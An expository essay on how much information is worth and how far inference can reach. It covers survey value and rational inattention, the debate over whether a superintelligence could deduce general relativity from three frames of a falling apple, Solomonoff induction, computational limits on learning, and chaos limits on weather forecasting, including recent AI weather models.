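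Many pairs of sources have no such ranking. Suppose survey A gives an "oil" result at every site with oil but also at half of the dry sites, while survey B gives a "dry" result at every dry site but also at half of the sites with oil. A "dry" result from survey A is always right. The company gets one at 30% of sites and avoids a loss of 70 each time, so survey A is worth 21. Survey B identifies half of the sites with oil for certain, and drilling only those brings in 0.2 × 200 = 40. Drilling without a survey brings in 38, so survey B is worth only 2.

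Survey B nevertheless provides more information, 0.32 bits compared with 0.28. It would also be worth more to a company that stood to gain or lose $100 million on the same site. That company would not drill without a survey, and it would gain $20 million in value from survey B but only $10 million from survey A.

No single measure of information can therefore rank all sources by usefulness. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* includes an equivalent condition from DeGroot (1962), which requires the better source to reduce expected uncertainty at least as much on every measure in a broad class, of which entropy is only one. The data-processing inequality guarantees that a garbling of a source has no more bits than the source itself, but a source with fewer bits than another is not necessarily a garbling of it.

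### Why a little information can be worth nothing

The test is worth nothing to the company until its accuracy reaches about 66%, when it supplies 0.07 bits of information. Above that, each additional percentage point of accuracy is worth $1.22 million. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1984 that this pattern is common. They showed that under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* explains that because free information is never harmful, information that is useful at all under those conditions must bring increasing returns over some range.

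*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) explains one reason a test can be worthless. When an agent has only a few possible actions, each is best for a range of beliefs, and information that keeps the agent's belief within the same range has no value. Drilling is best for any chance of oil above 26%. The company starts at 40%, so weak evidence can't change its decision. If it started at 26%, it would be indifferent between drilling and not drilling, and any test better than a coin toss would have some value.

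Economists have since debated how general the result is. In *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, Chade and Schlee (2001) point out that the original proof assumed a finite number of states and signals, which excludes most models of how much information people choose to acquire. They found conditions under which the result also holds more generally.

Whitmeyer's main objection is that the result depends on how the quantity of information is measured, as Radner and Stiglitz acknowledged. If the agent can choose the most useful information of a given size, with size measured by the expected fall in entropy or a similar quantity, then even the first small amount has a positive marginal value, and that value never rises as the amount grows.

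Suppose the company could replace the 60% test with one that identifies one in every 16 dry sites for certain and is inconclusive at every other site. This test also provides about 0.03 bits of information, but it saves the company 70 at 3.75% of all sites, so it is worth 2.6. The 60% test is worthless because it provides a little information about every site but never enough to change the decision. Whether a company can get the better kind of test depends on geology and instruments, and often it can't.

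### Rational inattention

Good applied his theorem to stored records as well as new observations. Looking something up is also an observation, so an agent should consult all its records if doing so takes practically no resources. With a large data stream, however, the resources needed to look usually matter most.

The economist Christopher Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, modeled limited attention by treating a person as a communication channel, in Shannon's sense, with limited capacity between what they observe and what they do. Sims (2005), in *Rational inattention*, notes that an investor can find vast amounts of information about individual stocks in newspapers and online for almost nothing, yet probably does not use it all. In this theory, ignoring most of it can be the best policy. A person chooses which facts to take in, and how precisely, to make the best decisions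 with a limited number of bits.

Suppose the manager of a fuel depot decides each morning how many truckloads to order. Demand from an airport and demand from local farms vary independently around their averages, following bell curves with standard deviations of 4 truckloads for the airport and 1 for the farms. The depot loses $1,000 times the square of the error in its order, measured in truckloads. If the manager ignores both variations and orders the average total demand, the expected loss is $1,000 × (4² + 1²) = $17,000 a day.

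The manager can absorb only a few bits from the hundreds of messages, schedules and weather reports that bear on both kinds of demand. If a quantity follows a bell curve, each bit about it can at best halve the remaining standard deviation, which divides the expected squared error by four. One bit about the airport's demand can therefore cut its share of the loss by 12, from 16 to 4, while one bit about the farms' demand can cut theirs by only 0.75, from 1 to 0.25.

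The manager should always attend to whichever source has the greater remaining error. The first two bits therefore go to the airport, which lowers its error to that of the farms. Any further bits should be split equally.

| Total bits per day | Bits for the airport | Bits for the farms | Expected daily loss ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
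| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |

A manager with two bits or fewer should ignore the farms completely, even though the information about them is free, accurate and relevant.

Instead of a fixed limit, attention may have a price per bit. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, give a formula for this case. Converted to bits and to the depot's losses, the share of the initial squared error that the manager should remove from each source is

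ξ = max(0, 1 − c / (1.39 σ²))

where c is the price of a bit in thousands of dollars and σ is the standard deviation of demand. The farms are worth no attention at all if a bit costs more than about $1,390. The airport is worth some attention until the price reaches about $22,200.

The calculation assumes that the manager has to study the two sources separately. The manager's order depends only on total demand, so a forecast of the total would use the same attention better. One bit about the total reduces the loss from 17 to 4.25, compared with 5 when the sources are studied separately, and three bits reduce it to 0.27, compared with 1. *Choosing what to pay attention to* (Fulton, 2022) shows more generally that agents often do best by learning about combinations of quantities, and may want fewer signals than there are quantities to track.

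The theory also predicts that people will sometimes pay no attention at all. In an example from Maćkowiak and colleagues, an employer decides whether to hire an applicant of unknown quality. If the employer is already confident enough that the applicant is good or bad, examining the application is not worthwhile, for much the same reason that the oil company ignores a weak test.

*Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2018) gives the theory some support. People in a laboratory changed how much attention they paid when the rewards changed, as the theory predicts, but the effort that attention took did not match Shannon's entropy. Maćkowiak and colleagues illustrate the problem with a task in which people judge the number of balls on a screen. Telling 49 balls from 51 is much harder than telling 10 from 90, even though both answers can provide the same number of bits.

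Bits are an even poorer measure of cost when the agent has to create the information. Sims compares running a clinical trial of a drug with stepping outside to check for rain. Each can supply one bit, but the trial costs far more, and a greater capacity to process information would not make it cheaper. Maćkowiak and colleagues recount another of Sims's examples, in which a prospector can find out whether there is oil only by drilling a test well, and the drilling is the main cost.

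### What greater capability changes

An agent that needs less effort to attend to each source can combine many that would each be worthless alone. Suppose the oil company can run several 60% tests whose errors are independent. One test is worth nothing, but two are worth 2.3, because two "dry" results together lower the chance of oil to 23%, below the 26% at which drilling breaks even. Ten tests are worth 13.3 and a hundred are worth about 39.5. So it would be a mistake to discard a source just because it never changes a decision by itself. But if the tests all make the same errors, even a hundred are worth nothing, because they provide the same information as one.

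The tests can't be worth more than 42 to the company, no matter how many it runs or how well it analyzes them. The depot has a similar limit. Perfect knowledge of demand would save $17,000 a day, and two bits of attention save $15,000 of that, so a manager with unlimited attention could save only another $2,000.

These limits hold for a fixed set of actions and payoffs. A more capable company might find new ways to use the same information. Suppose it finds a buyer who will pay $20 million for the site at any time before drilling, whatever the tests show. Without a test, the company should still drill, because drilling is worth 38 on average. But after a "dry" result from the 60% test, drilling is worth only 13.1 on average, so the company should sell. A "dry" result comes up 52% of the time, so the previously worthless test is now worth 0.52 × (20 − 13.1) = 3.6. The value of perfect knowledge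 rises from 42 to 54, because the company would sell every dry site for 20 instead of drilling it and losing 70.

Greater capability can also make information less valuable. Suppose better engineering makes every well $50 million cheaper to drill, so the company gains $250 million if it finds oil and loses $20 million if the site is dry. Drilling without a test is now worth $88 million on average, and perfect knowledge would add only $12 million. The 80% test, which was worth $17.6 million before, is now worth nothing because drilling is profitable on average even after a "dry" result.

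## What a mind could infer from three frames of a falling apple

The gambler and the oil company knew what their data were about before they saw any. An agent without that knowledge must also work out what kind of world produced its data. In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human's, would be considering Einstein's theory of gravity, general relativity, as a hypothesis by the third webcam frame of a falling apple.

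### The flickering stars

Most of the essay is a story. On an alternative Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker, one per second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. People read the flickers as ones and zeros. They soon notice that the digits fall into groups of 32 and that the sequence nearly repeats after 16,384 digits, much as one row of a picture resembles the next. The flickering stops after 4,194,304 digits, or about a month and a half.

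Scientists spend the next ten years on this single frame. To test their theories, they show new students only the first 32 of its 256 rows and see how well the students' models predict the rest. Two theories survive, one that the frame shows objects in a five-dimensional space and the other that it shows a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. The first 128 digits of the second frame are enough to decide in favor of the objects. The third frame shows how the objects accelerate, the fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the scientists expected.

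Yudkowsky accepts that a given amount of data limits what anyone can deduce. On average, one more bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. Suppose the hypotheses that predict a 1 have a share p of that probability, and those that predict a 0 have the rest. A 1 arrives with probability p and eliminates 1 − p, while a 0 arrives with probability 1 − p and eliminates p. The expected amount eliminated is therefore 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half.

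This limit is very loose. The digits in the first frame could in principle single out one hypothesis from 2^4,194,304, a number more than 1.2 million digits long. Yudkowsky argues that when people hear that a quantity has a bound, they assume the bound is a familiar size.

He doubted that any mind, even a superintelligence, would ever come close to using its sensory data efficiently. He would bet against it, but not at extreme odds, because he did not trust his ability to set limits on a superintelligence.

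### Solomonoff induction

The limit Yudkowsky had in mind comes from Solomonoff induction, a prediction method Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about what produced the data. A program k binary digits long starts with a probability of about 2^−k, so adding ten digits to a program makes it about a thousand times less likely. The forecaster discards programs that contradict the data and averages the predictions of the rest, weighted by their probabilities. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes this as combining Occam's preference for simple explanations with Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits.

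A hypothesis with a starting probability of 2^−k needs about k bits of evidence to become about as likely as not. Suppose a law starts at 2^−20, or about one in a million, and its rivals predict each binary digit no better than a coin flip. Each digit the law predicts correctly doubles its odds. After 20 correct digits, the law is about as likely as all its rivals together, and after 30 it is about a thousand times as likely.

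Three uncompressed high-definition video frames would supply about 150 million digits of data, whereas the basic laws of physics might take only about 500 digits to write down, according to an estimate that one of Yudkowsky's readers attributes to him. But a digit is evidence for one hypothesis over another only if the two give it different probabilities. If two laws predict the same frames, no number of those frames will change the laws' relative odds.

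Solomonoff also proved that the method predicts well. Let μ be the probability that the true law gives to the next digit being a 1, let M be the probability that Solomonoff induction gives it, and let K be the length of the shortest program for the true law. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) states the result:

expected total of (M − μ)² over all future digits ≤ K ln 2 / 2 ≈ 0.35 K

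The squared gap is how much the forecaster's expected Brier score exceeds that of someone who knows the true law. If the law takes 1,000 binary digits to write down, the total excess is at most about 350, even over an endless stream. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this the key result that justifies using the method on long sequences of low complexity.

The theorem is about forecasts, though, not about finding the right law. A forecaster can predict every frame of a falling apple almost perfectly while dividing its belief among many wrong laws that make the same predictions about apples.

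### What three frames can show

The computational physicist who writes as titotal made this kind of objection in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the superintelligence would give these theories a substantial probability, not just write down their equations while playing with mathematics.

Such a mind would learn a great deal from the first few frames, as titotal agrees. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, markings near its center move farther than those near its edge. Some markings disappear around one side and new ones appear on the other, which suggests that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object. The third frame can show that the apple is speeding up.

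Suppose the camera takes 30 frames per second, and the apple has fallen distances y₁, y₂ and y₃ in three successive frames. If its acceleration is a and the time between frames is t, then

y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁ = at²

For an apple on Earth, this comes to 1.1 centimeters. The observer sees it only as a number of pixels, and would need to know the apple's size and the time between frames to convert it to meters per second squared. Three frames also can't show that the acceleration is constant. A path with constant acceleration has three unknowns (starting position, starting speed and acceleration), so some such path fits any three positions exactly. Testing whether the acceleration is constant takes at least a fourth frame. The benefit of further frames shrinks quickly, and titotal asks what frame 2,001 could add to the first 2,000.

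Newton's theory goes much further than constant acceleration. Under it, all masses attract each other with a force inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. An observer could test this by checking whether gravity is stronger nearer the ground, but over a fall of one meter the difference is tiny.

| Explanation of the fall | How much the acceleration changes over one meter |
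|---|---|
| The ground pulls on everything with a constant force | not at all |
| The camera is in a spaceship that is speeding up steadily | not at all |
| The apple and an unseen planet attract each other, as in Newton's theory | about 3 parts in 10 million |
| General relativity | the same as Newton's, to within one part in a billion |

If each pixel covers a millimeter, the 1.1 centimeters span about 11 pixels, so the camera could measure the acceleration to within perhaps 1%. That measurement could not distinguish between any of these explanations.

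Another test would be whether two apples attract each other. For two 0.1-kilogram apples half a meter apart, titotal puts the force at about two trillionths of a newton. (The post understates the resulting acceleration about tenfold, but this doesn't affect the argument.) With no other forces, each apple would move about a billionth of a meter in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Averaging over many videos would not necessarily help, because two apples side by side also change the flow of air between them. To someone who has never heard of the Earth, two apples that fall side by side without approaching each other look like evidence against Newton's theory.

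Color is no more helpful. A physicist can learn a lot about matter from a spectrum, which records how much light arrives at each wavelength, but a webcam records only three totals for each pixel, measured through red, green and blue filters. Many different spectra give the same three totals, which is why a screen can show yellow by mixing red and green light. The bend of a blade of grass depends on its weight and stiffness, and the observer knows neither.

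At the end of the post, titotal reveals that its pictures of an apple and some grass came from computer animations whose code included neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory of gravity. No mind, however intelligent, could have reasoned correctly from those pictures to general relativity, because the theory was not used to make them.

### Replies to titotal

Readers of the post defended parts of Yudkowsky's claim. One pointed out that general relativity and Newton's theory make almost the same predictions for everyday objects, so the frames can't be evidence for Newton's theory over Einstein's. Any preference for Newton's would have to come from the starting probabilities, and those might be similar. Newton's law takes fewer symbols to write, but a mind as familiar with curved spaces as people are with flat ones could write Einstein's equations in one line. When titotal objected that nobody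 would use general relativity to program a simulated apple, the reader replied that Solomonoff induction weights programs by their length, regardless of how long they take to run.

titotal conceded that general relativity might well be the simpler theory for someone who knew what Einstein knew, including the laws of electricity and magnetism and the evidence that light always travels at the same speed. But three pictures of an apple don't contain that evidence. The reader declined to defend the claim about three frames.

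Both theories can explain the apple's fall only if there is an unseen planet some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. A shorter theory is that things accelerate downward at a constant rate. If describing the planet and the law of attraction takes 100 more bits, the theory of attraction starts out about 10³⁰ times less likely, and it stays that way until the observer sees something that constant acceleration can't explain.

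Other readers argued that a real scene would provide such evidence. Shadows show where the light comes from, and drops of water on the apple bend it. One reader suggested that a superintelligence could work out the laws of electricity and magnetism from the light and then relativity, which is roughly the route Einstein took. A spectrograph, which measures the spectrum of light, would make this much easier, and titotal agreed that it might lead to the guess that light comes in discrete amounts. But another reader noted that ordinary cameras are too noisy to record fine details of a spectrum by accident.

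Another objection is that a hypothesis needs more than the laws of physics to predict pixels. It also has to specify that there is a camera on a planet with apples, and where the camera points. One reader called these details bridge rules and argued that they take far more digits to describe than the laws do. Solomonoff induction penalizes the length of both equally, so after a few frames it would probably favor hypotheses with the wrong laws and simpler bridge rules.

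Another reader guessed that the bridge rules would fit into about a megabyte, or 8 million binary digits, and that a gigabyte of video might be enough to find the laws. If that guess is right, three frames are a poor basis for inferring general relativity, even in theory. Solomonoff's theorem would allow a total excess error of 2.8 million, or an average of 0.018 for each of the 150 million digits in the frames. That is a useful limit on the error in predicting pixels, but errors that small could easily hide the difference between two theories of gravity.

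Yudkowsky's claim is partly right. The number of bits in a few frames isn't what limits human inference, and a superintelligence would probably notice patterns in them that no human would. It could also include general relativity among its hypotheses, but this is little evidence of what the apple contributes, because Solomonoff induction includes every computable theory before the first frame arrives. Yudkowsky's stronger claim fails because the frames would not give the observer a good reason to believe general relativity over simpler explanations.

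For many purposes this failure would not matter. All four explanations in the table predict the same fall to within a few parts in ten million, so an agent that only wanted to catch the apple would act the same way whichever one it believed. The difference would matter to an agent that wanted to launch a satellite, and that agent would need other data to choose between the explanations.

### Learning to predict pseudorandom numbers

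Solomonoff induction also assumes unlimited computation. No computer can carry it out exactly, because some programs run forever without producing an answer and no general method can identify them all. Even a crude version that tried one program after another would be hopeless, because there are about 10¹⁵⁰ programs of 500 binary digits, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A real mind would instead have to find the laws of physics from hints, as physicists do.

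Pseudorandom numbers are a good test of how much can be inferred from limited evidence, since a short rule determines them completely. One of the simplest generators multiplies the last number by a constant, adds another constant, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a third number, m. Multiplying by 5, adding 3 and using m = 16 gives 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11 and so on. Even and odd numbers alternate, though the sequence looks haphazard at first.

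In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025), Tao, Doshi and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, on sequences like this. With m fixed at values up to about 4.3 billion, the networks learned to continue sequences whose other two constants were not in the training data.

In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) tried a harder family of generators, which scramble each number and output only part of it. The networks still learned to predict them, but needed to see about ½√m numbers from a new sequence to reach 90% accuracy. That is 128 numbers when m is 65,536 and 1,024 when m is about 4.2 million. NumPy, a widely used programming library, uses a generator from this family with m = 2¹²⁸. If the same rule held at that scale, a network would need about nine billion billion numbers.

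The order of the training data mattered too. For m of about a million or more, the networks made almost no progress within the training budget unless they had first trained on smaller generators. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) argues that in physics, too, the order in which a learner with limited computation sees its data can change what it is able to learn.

Cryptographers design stronger generators to leave no usable hints. Suppose such a generator turns a secret seed of 128 random binary digits into a billion digits of output. Each possible seed is a hypothesis with a starting probability of 2^−128, so about 128 digits of output should narrow the choice to one or a few seeds. An observer with unlimited computation could then predict almost all the rest. But a computer that tested a billion billion seeds per second would take about eleven trillion years to try them all.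 The other 999,999,872 digits add almost no information about the seed and don't make this search feasible.

### Usable information

For an agent with limited computation, a better measure of what data contain is the usable information in X about Y, which Xu and colleagues write as

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Here V is the set of forecasting methods the observer can use. If a method gives probability p to the actual outcome, its surprise is −log₂ p bits. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average surprise that any method in V can achieve when given X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without X.

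Suppose two lamps are each on half the time, independently, and an observer wants to predict whether they are in the same state. The two lamps together determine the answer, so they supply one bit of mutual information. But if the observer's methods can use only one lamp at a time, the best forecast is always 50%, and the lamps supply no usable information. If a small circuit compares the lamps and lights a third one when they match, the third lamp supplies one usable bit.

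The original lamps already supplied the same one bit about the answer, so the circuit adds no mutual information and doesn't violate the data-processing inequality. It changes only how much work is left for the observer.

Unlike mutual information, the usable information that X provides about Y can also differ from what Y provides about X. A computer can multiply two large primes almost instantly, but finding the primes from their product can be infeasible, even though the product determines them.

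Xu and colleagues illustrated this with 20-frame films of two handwritten digits moving according to fixed rules. Every pair of frames had the same mutual information, so that measure could not show which frames were close together in time. They then measured how much one frame helped a particular neural network predict another, and from this they could recover the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart. In a second set of films, where the digits moved partly at random, they recovered the order perfectly.

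### Epiplexity

Usable information measures how well an observer can predict, but not how much structure it has to learn to do so. Finzi and colleagues measure the two separately. They also limit the computation used to find a method as well as to run it, while Xu and colleagues limit only the methods themselves. Suppose the observer has time T. Among all programs P that can assign probabilities to the data X within that time, choose the one that minimizes

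length of P + average of log₂ (1 / P(X))

The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, and the second term is the part that still looks random to this observer. A repeating pattern such as 010101 is low in both, since a short program predicts it exactly. Fair coin tosses have almost no epiplexity but maximum randomness.

Good pseudorandom output has almost the same values as the coin. Finzi and colleagues prove this for any observer whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the data. With the 128-digit seed, Shannon's measure gives the billion digits of output an entropy of only 128 bits, but to such an observer they look like nearly a billion bits of pure chance. (The proof assumes that cryptographers are right about the generator's security.)

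Many kinds of data fall between these extremes. Finzi and colleagues trained neural networks on three cellular automata, each a row of 64 cells that were either on or off. At each step, a rule set each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbors. The networks were given the starting row and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under the first rule, they soon did so almost perfectly. Under the second, they made no progress, as if the rows were completely random. Under the third, they kept improving as training went on because there were patterns to learn, and this data had by far the highest epiplexity. The three rules are about equally short, so the length of a law is a poor guide to how hard its consequences are to predict.

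Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of the apple, because the network had to allow for causes it could not see. The experiment used 32 cells, four steps and the second of these rules, and hid up to five cells of the starting row. With h cells hidden, there were 2^h possible starting rows, so even a perfect forecaster would be left with h bits of uncertainty about the final row. The network reached this limit each time, but the computation it needed grew exponentially with h, as it would if the network tried every possible starting row and discarded those that didn't fit. Five hidden cells leave only 32 possibilities, but a hundred would leave about 10³⁰.

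Extra computation can sometimes reveal a simpler explanation. In another experiment with the third rule, networks with a small compute budget did best by learning many separate facts about the patterns that move along the row and what happens when they collide. Above a certain budget, a network that worked through the intermediate steps suddenly did better. Its epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because it had found the short rule and now had enough computation to apply it repeatedly.

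Yudkowsky's ideal observer does the same with the whole universe by simulating every simple set of physical laws until one matches the data. Finzi and colleagues accept that such a program might describe natural data much more briefly than any neural network does, but they expect it would need more computation than any physically possible observer could have. For real observers, most of an image remains unpredictable. When they trained networks on a large set of small images, more than 99% of the information was random by their measure, and most of that was the exact values of pixels.

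An observer with limited computing power can't always tell why its predictions fail. By definition, it can't distinguish a good pseudorandom generator's output from real coin tosses, so it can't know whether a faster computer would help. The reason is clearer with the apple, because someone who already knows the rival theories can calculate that their predictions differ by far less than a pixel. Deciding between them takes better instruments, not more computation. To measure the attraction between two objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish used a 160-kilogram ball, a sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out drafts. The evidence that favored Einstein over Newton came from a discrepancy of about 40 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit, and from starlight that bends by 1.75 arcseconds as it grazes the Sun.

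## How far ahead the weather can be predicted

Better instruments would help someone choose between theories of gravity, but in some systems even enormously better measurements extend forecasts only slightly. The weather is the best-known example, though a simplified game of pinball shows why with much less physics.

### Twelve bounces

Jeffrey Heninger, who has written about the limits of superintelligence for the research group AI Impacts, imagined a flat, frictionless pinball table with three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimeters, and the gap L between any two is 5 centimeters. The player wants to predict the ball's path as it bounces among the disks.

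Suppose the player's estimate of where the ball will strike a disk is off by a tiny distance e. Because the disk is curved, its surface at the true point of impact is tilted by an extra angle of at least e/R. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrives, so the error in its new direction is twice the error in the tilt, or 2e/R. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, its position is off by at least

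2Le/R = 5e

Every bounce therefore multiplies the error by five or more. If the player knows the starting position to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ meters, the error after 12 bounces is 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ meters, or 2.4 centimeters. This is more than the radius of a disk, so the player can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk.

| Error in the starting position | Most bounces before the error reaches a disk's radius |
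|---|---|
| 1 millimeter | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometer | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometer | 10.4 |
| The width of an atom (0.1 nanometers) | 11.9 |
| A tenth of the width of an atom | 13.3 |

Measuring to within the width of an atom instead of a millimeter is ten million times more precise, but it allows only about six times as many bounces to be predicted. A further tenfold improvement adds only 1.4 bounces.

Heninger treats the width of an atom as the best precision physics allows because, by Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, measuring the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. This limit is too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a meter per second, the principle alone would allow an error as small as about 10⁻¹⁷ meters, ten million times smaller than an atom. Even that precision would extend the forecast only to about 22 bounces.

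The same reasoning applies to any system in which small errors grow exponentially, which is the usual mark of a chaotic system. If an error starts at size e₀ and doubles every d days, the number of days it takes to reach size E is

T = d × log₂(E / e₀)

When E is the error of a forecast that always gives the long-run average, T is the prediction horizon, the time after which a forecast is no better than that average. Halving the starting error extends the horizon by one doubling time, and cutting it to a tenth extends the horizon by 3.3 doubling times, however accurate the measurements already are.

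The rule can also be stated in bits. Knowing the ball's position to within an atom's width takes about 28 more bits than knowing it to within a disk's radius. Each bounce uses up log₂ 5, or about 2.3, of those bits, so none are left after 12 bounces.

The number of weather instruments needed grows much faster than the forecast horizon. A network can't properly detect weather features smaller than the distance between its instruments. Detecting features a tenth as wide would take about a thousand times as many instruments, because they would have to be ten times closer together in all three dimensions.

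### Why the atmosphere may be worse

Under this rule, accurate enough measurements would allow forecasts as far ahead as anyone liked. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere might have a limit of predictability that no improvement in measurement could extend.

Air motions range from gusts a few meters wide to weather systems thousands of kilometers across, and the small ones change fastest. An error about a gust soon becomes an error about a cloud, then a thunderstorm, and eventually the path of a weather system. Better measurements remove errors in the larger motions but leave those in the smaller ones, where errors grow faster.

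In a standard theory of turbulence, features eight times smaller change four times as fast. Suppose errors in features 125 kilometers wide take nine days to ruin a forecast of features 1,000 kilometers wide. Errors in features 16 kilometers wide then take a quarter of that time, or 2.25 days, to spread to features 125 kilometers wide. Each step down in size adds a quarter as much time as the step before, so the total can never exceed

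9 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 12 days

| Width of the largest features with errors at the start | Days until the large-scale forecast fails |
|---|---|
| 125 kilometers | 9 |
| 16 kilometers | 11.25 |
| 2 kilometers | 11.8 |
| 250 meters | 11.95 |
| Anything smaller | less than 12 |

In this example, a forecaster who knew everything about features wider than 2 kilometers could extend the forecast by less than five hours, even with perfect measurements of everything smaller. Some researchers call this the real butterfly effect, to distinguish it from the ordinary chaos of the pinball table, where each tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same number of predictable bounces.

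The length of the limit is less certain than the argument for it. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the usual figure of two weeks to Charney and colleagues, who found in 1966 that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Lorenz later acknowledged that his model was a poor guide to the real atmosphere's limit because it left out friction and the process by which large storms draw energy from temperature differences.

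More realistic models give slightly longer limits. According to Vonich and Hakim's summary, Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 that cutting the error in today's starting data to a tenth of its current size would extend skill in the mid-latitudes to about 15 days. If forecasts now last about ten days, that is a gain of about five days, which matches the logarithmic rule if errors double every day and a half. If Lorenz was right, the next tenfold cut in error would add less than that.

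Other researchers have run a detailed model twice from nearly identical starting conditions. The difference between the two runs grew for 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics before leveling off. One run represents the real weather, and the other represents a forecast made with a perfect model and almost perfect measurements. Averaging many forecasts can help because some of their random errors cancel out. Buizza and Leutbecher found in 2015 that this extended forecast skill to about 23 days.

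### How far AI forecasts reach now

Weather models have traditionally been programs that solve the equations of physics. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that neural networks trained on past weather now outperform the best of these programs on many common measures, with a tiny fraction of the computation. Most are trained on about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They take the state of the atmosphere at one time, predict its state 6 to 24 hours later, and use that prediction as the starting point for the next.

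Lorenz and others had doubted that anyone could forecast well from past data alone, and one estimate was that it would take 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate was for forecasting by finding a past day that closely resembles today and expecting the same weather to follow. A neural network instead learns a general rule for how weather changes, and it can apply what it learns from one region to similar events in another. The estimate therefore applies only to forecasting by matching past days.

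Forecasters often measure skill by the anomaly correlation. They subtract the average for the time of year from both the forecast and the actual weather, then calculate how closely the remaining patterns match. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast unrelated to the outcome scores about 0. By convention, a forecast counts as useful if it scores at least 0.6, which means it can account for at least 0.6², or 36%, of the variation around the average.

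By this standard, Pangu-Weather, a network from the Chinese company Huawei, can usefully forecast up to 9.3 days ahead the pattern of high and low pressure at a height of about 5.5 kilometers. For a similar network that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained, the limit is 9.1 days. Both figures come from research tests on past weather. Leading weather centers, including the European one, have begun to use AI models in their regular service, and a single forecast from these models is probably also useful for nine or ten days.

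### Forecasts made with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim used AI to test whether the two-week limit is real. They worked with a small version of Google DeepMind's GraphCast, a neural network that divides the globe into cells about 110 kilometers wide. With a neural network, unlike with most traditional weather models, a computer can easily calculate how a slight change in each starting value would affect the forecast's error days later.

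They began with the ERA5 data for a given time, ran a two-day forecast and compared it with what had happened. They then changed the starting values slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this up to 100 times. Next they made the forecast three days longer and started again from the improved values. The process took about four hours for each start time on a powerful graphics processor.

Vonich and Hakim did this for 732 start times, two for each day of 2020, using forecasts of up to 14 days. The new starting conditions reduced the squared error at ten days by an average of 86%, which makes the typical error a little over a third as large. Across all start times, the reductions ranged from 77% to 91%.

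For 61 of the start times, they used more precise arithmetic and extended the forecasts to 32 days. The anomaly correlation for the pressure pattern then stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days and remained statistically significant for 33 days. At the threshold of significance, a correlation of about 0.32, a forecast accounts for a tenth of the variation. The changes to the starting values were about as large as the usual errors in such data, so the new values could plausibly describe the weather at the time.

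But nobody could have made these forecasts in advance, because Vonich and Hakim used the later weather to find the starting conditions. They describe their result as proof that such starting conditions exist and leave open whether anyone could find them in time to use them.

Forecasters can't simply reuse the corrections either. When Vonich and Hakim added the average correction to every start time, the error fell by only 1–2%. Most of each correction was specific to that day's weather, and corrections a few days apart had little in common.

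If the new starting conditions were closer to the true state of the atmosphere, they should also improve forecasts from other models. Vonich and Hakim tried them in Pangu-Weather, where the benefit was greatest at four days, with squared error falling by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Some forecasts got worse. Part of the difference between the models arises because GraphCast starts from two moments six hours apart and Pangu-Weather can use only one of them. But many of the changes to the starting conditions probably compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

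Some evidence suggests that the corrections partly addressed real errors in ERA5. On average they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and weather balloon measurements suggest that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak. The method also worked about as well in 12 cases that used a different reconstruction of past weather.

### Wrong starting data or a wrong model

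In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026), Vonich and Hakim adjusted GraphCast itself, rather than the starting data, to fit each of 36 ten-day stretches of weather that began in 2017.

| What they adjusted | Reduction in squared error over ten days |
|---|---|
| The starting conditions | 79% |
| The model | 76% |
| Both | 80% |
| The model, with a separate adjustment for each day | 87% |

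Correcting the model therefore helped about as much as correcting the starting data, even though the two can't each have caused nearly all of the error. A model adjustment described by only 1,536 numbers, in a network with about 36 million, reduced the error on day ten by 71%.

Chaos probably explains much of this. Small changes have large effects after a few days, so someone who already knows the outcome can adjust a forecast in many ways to match it. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that any particular change was correct.

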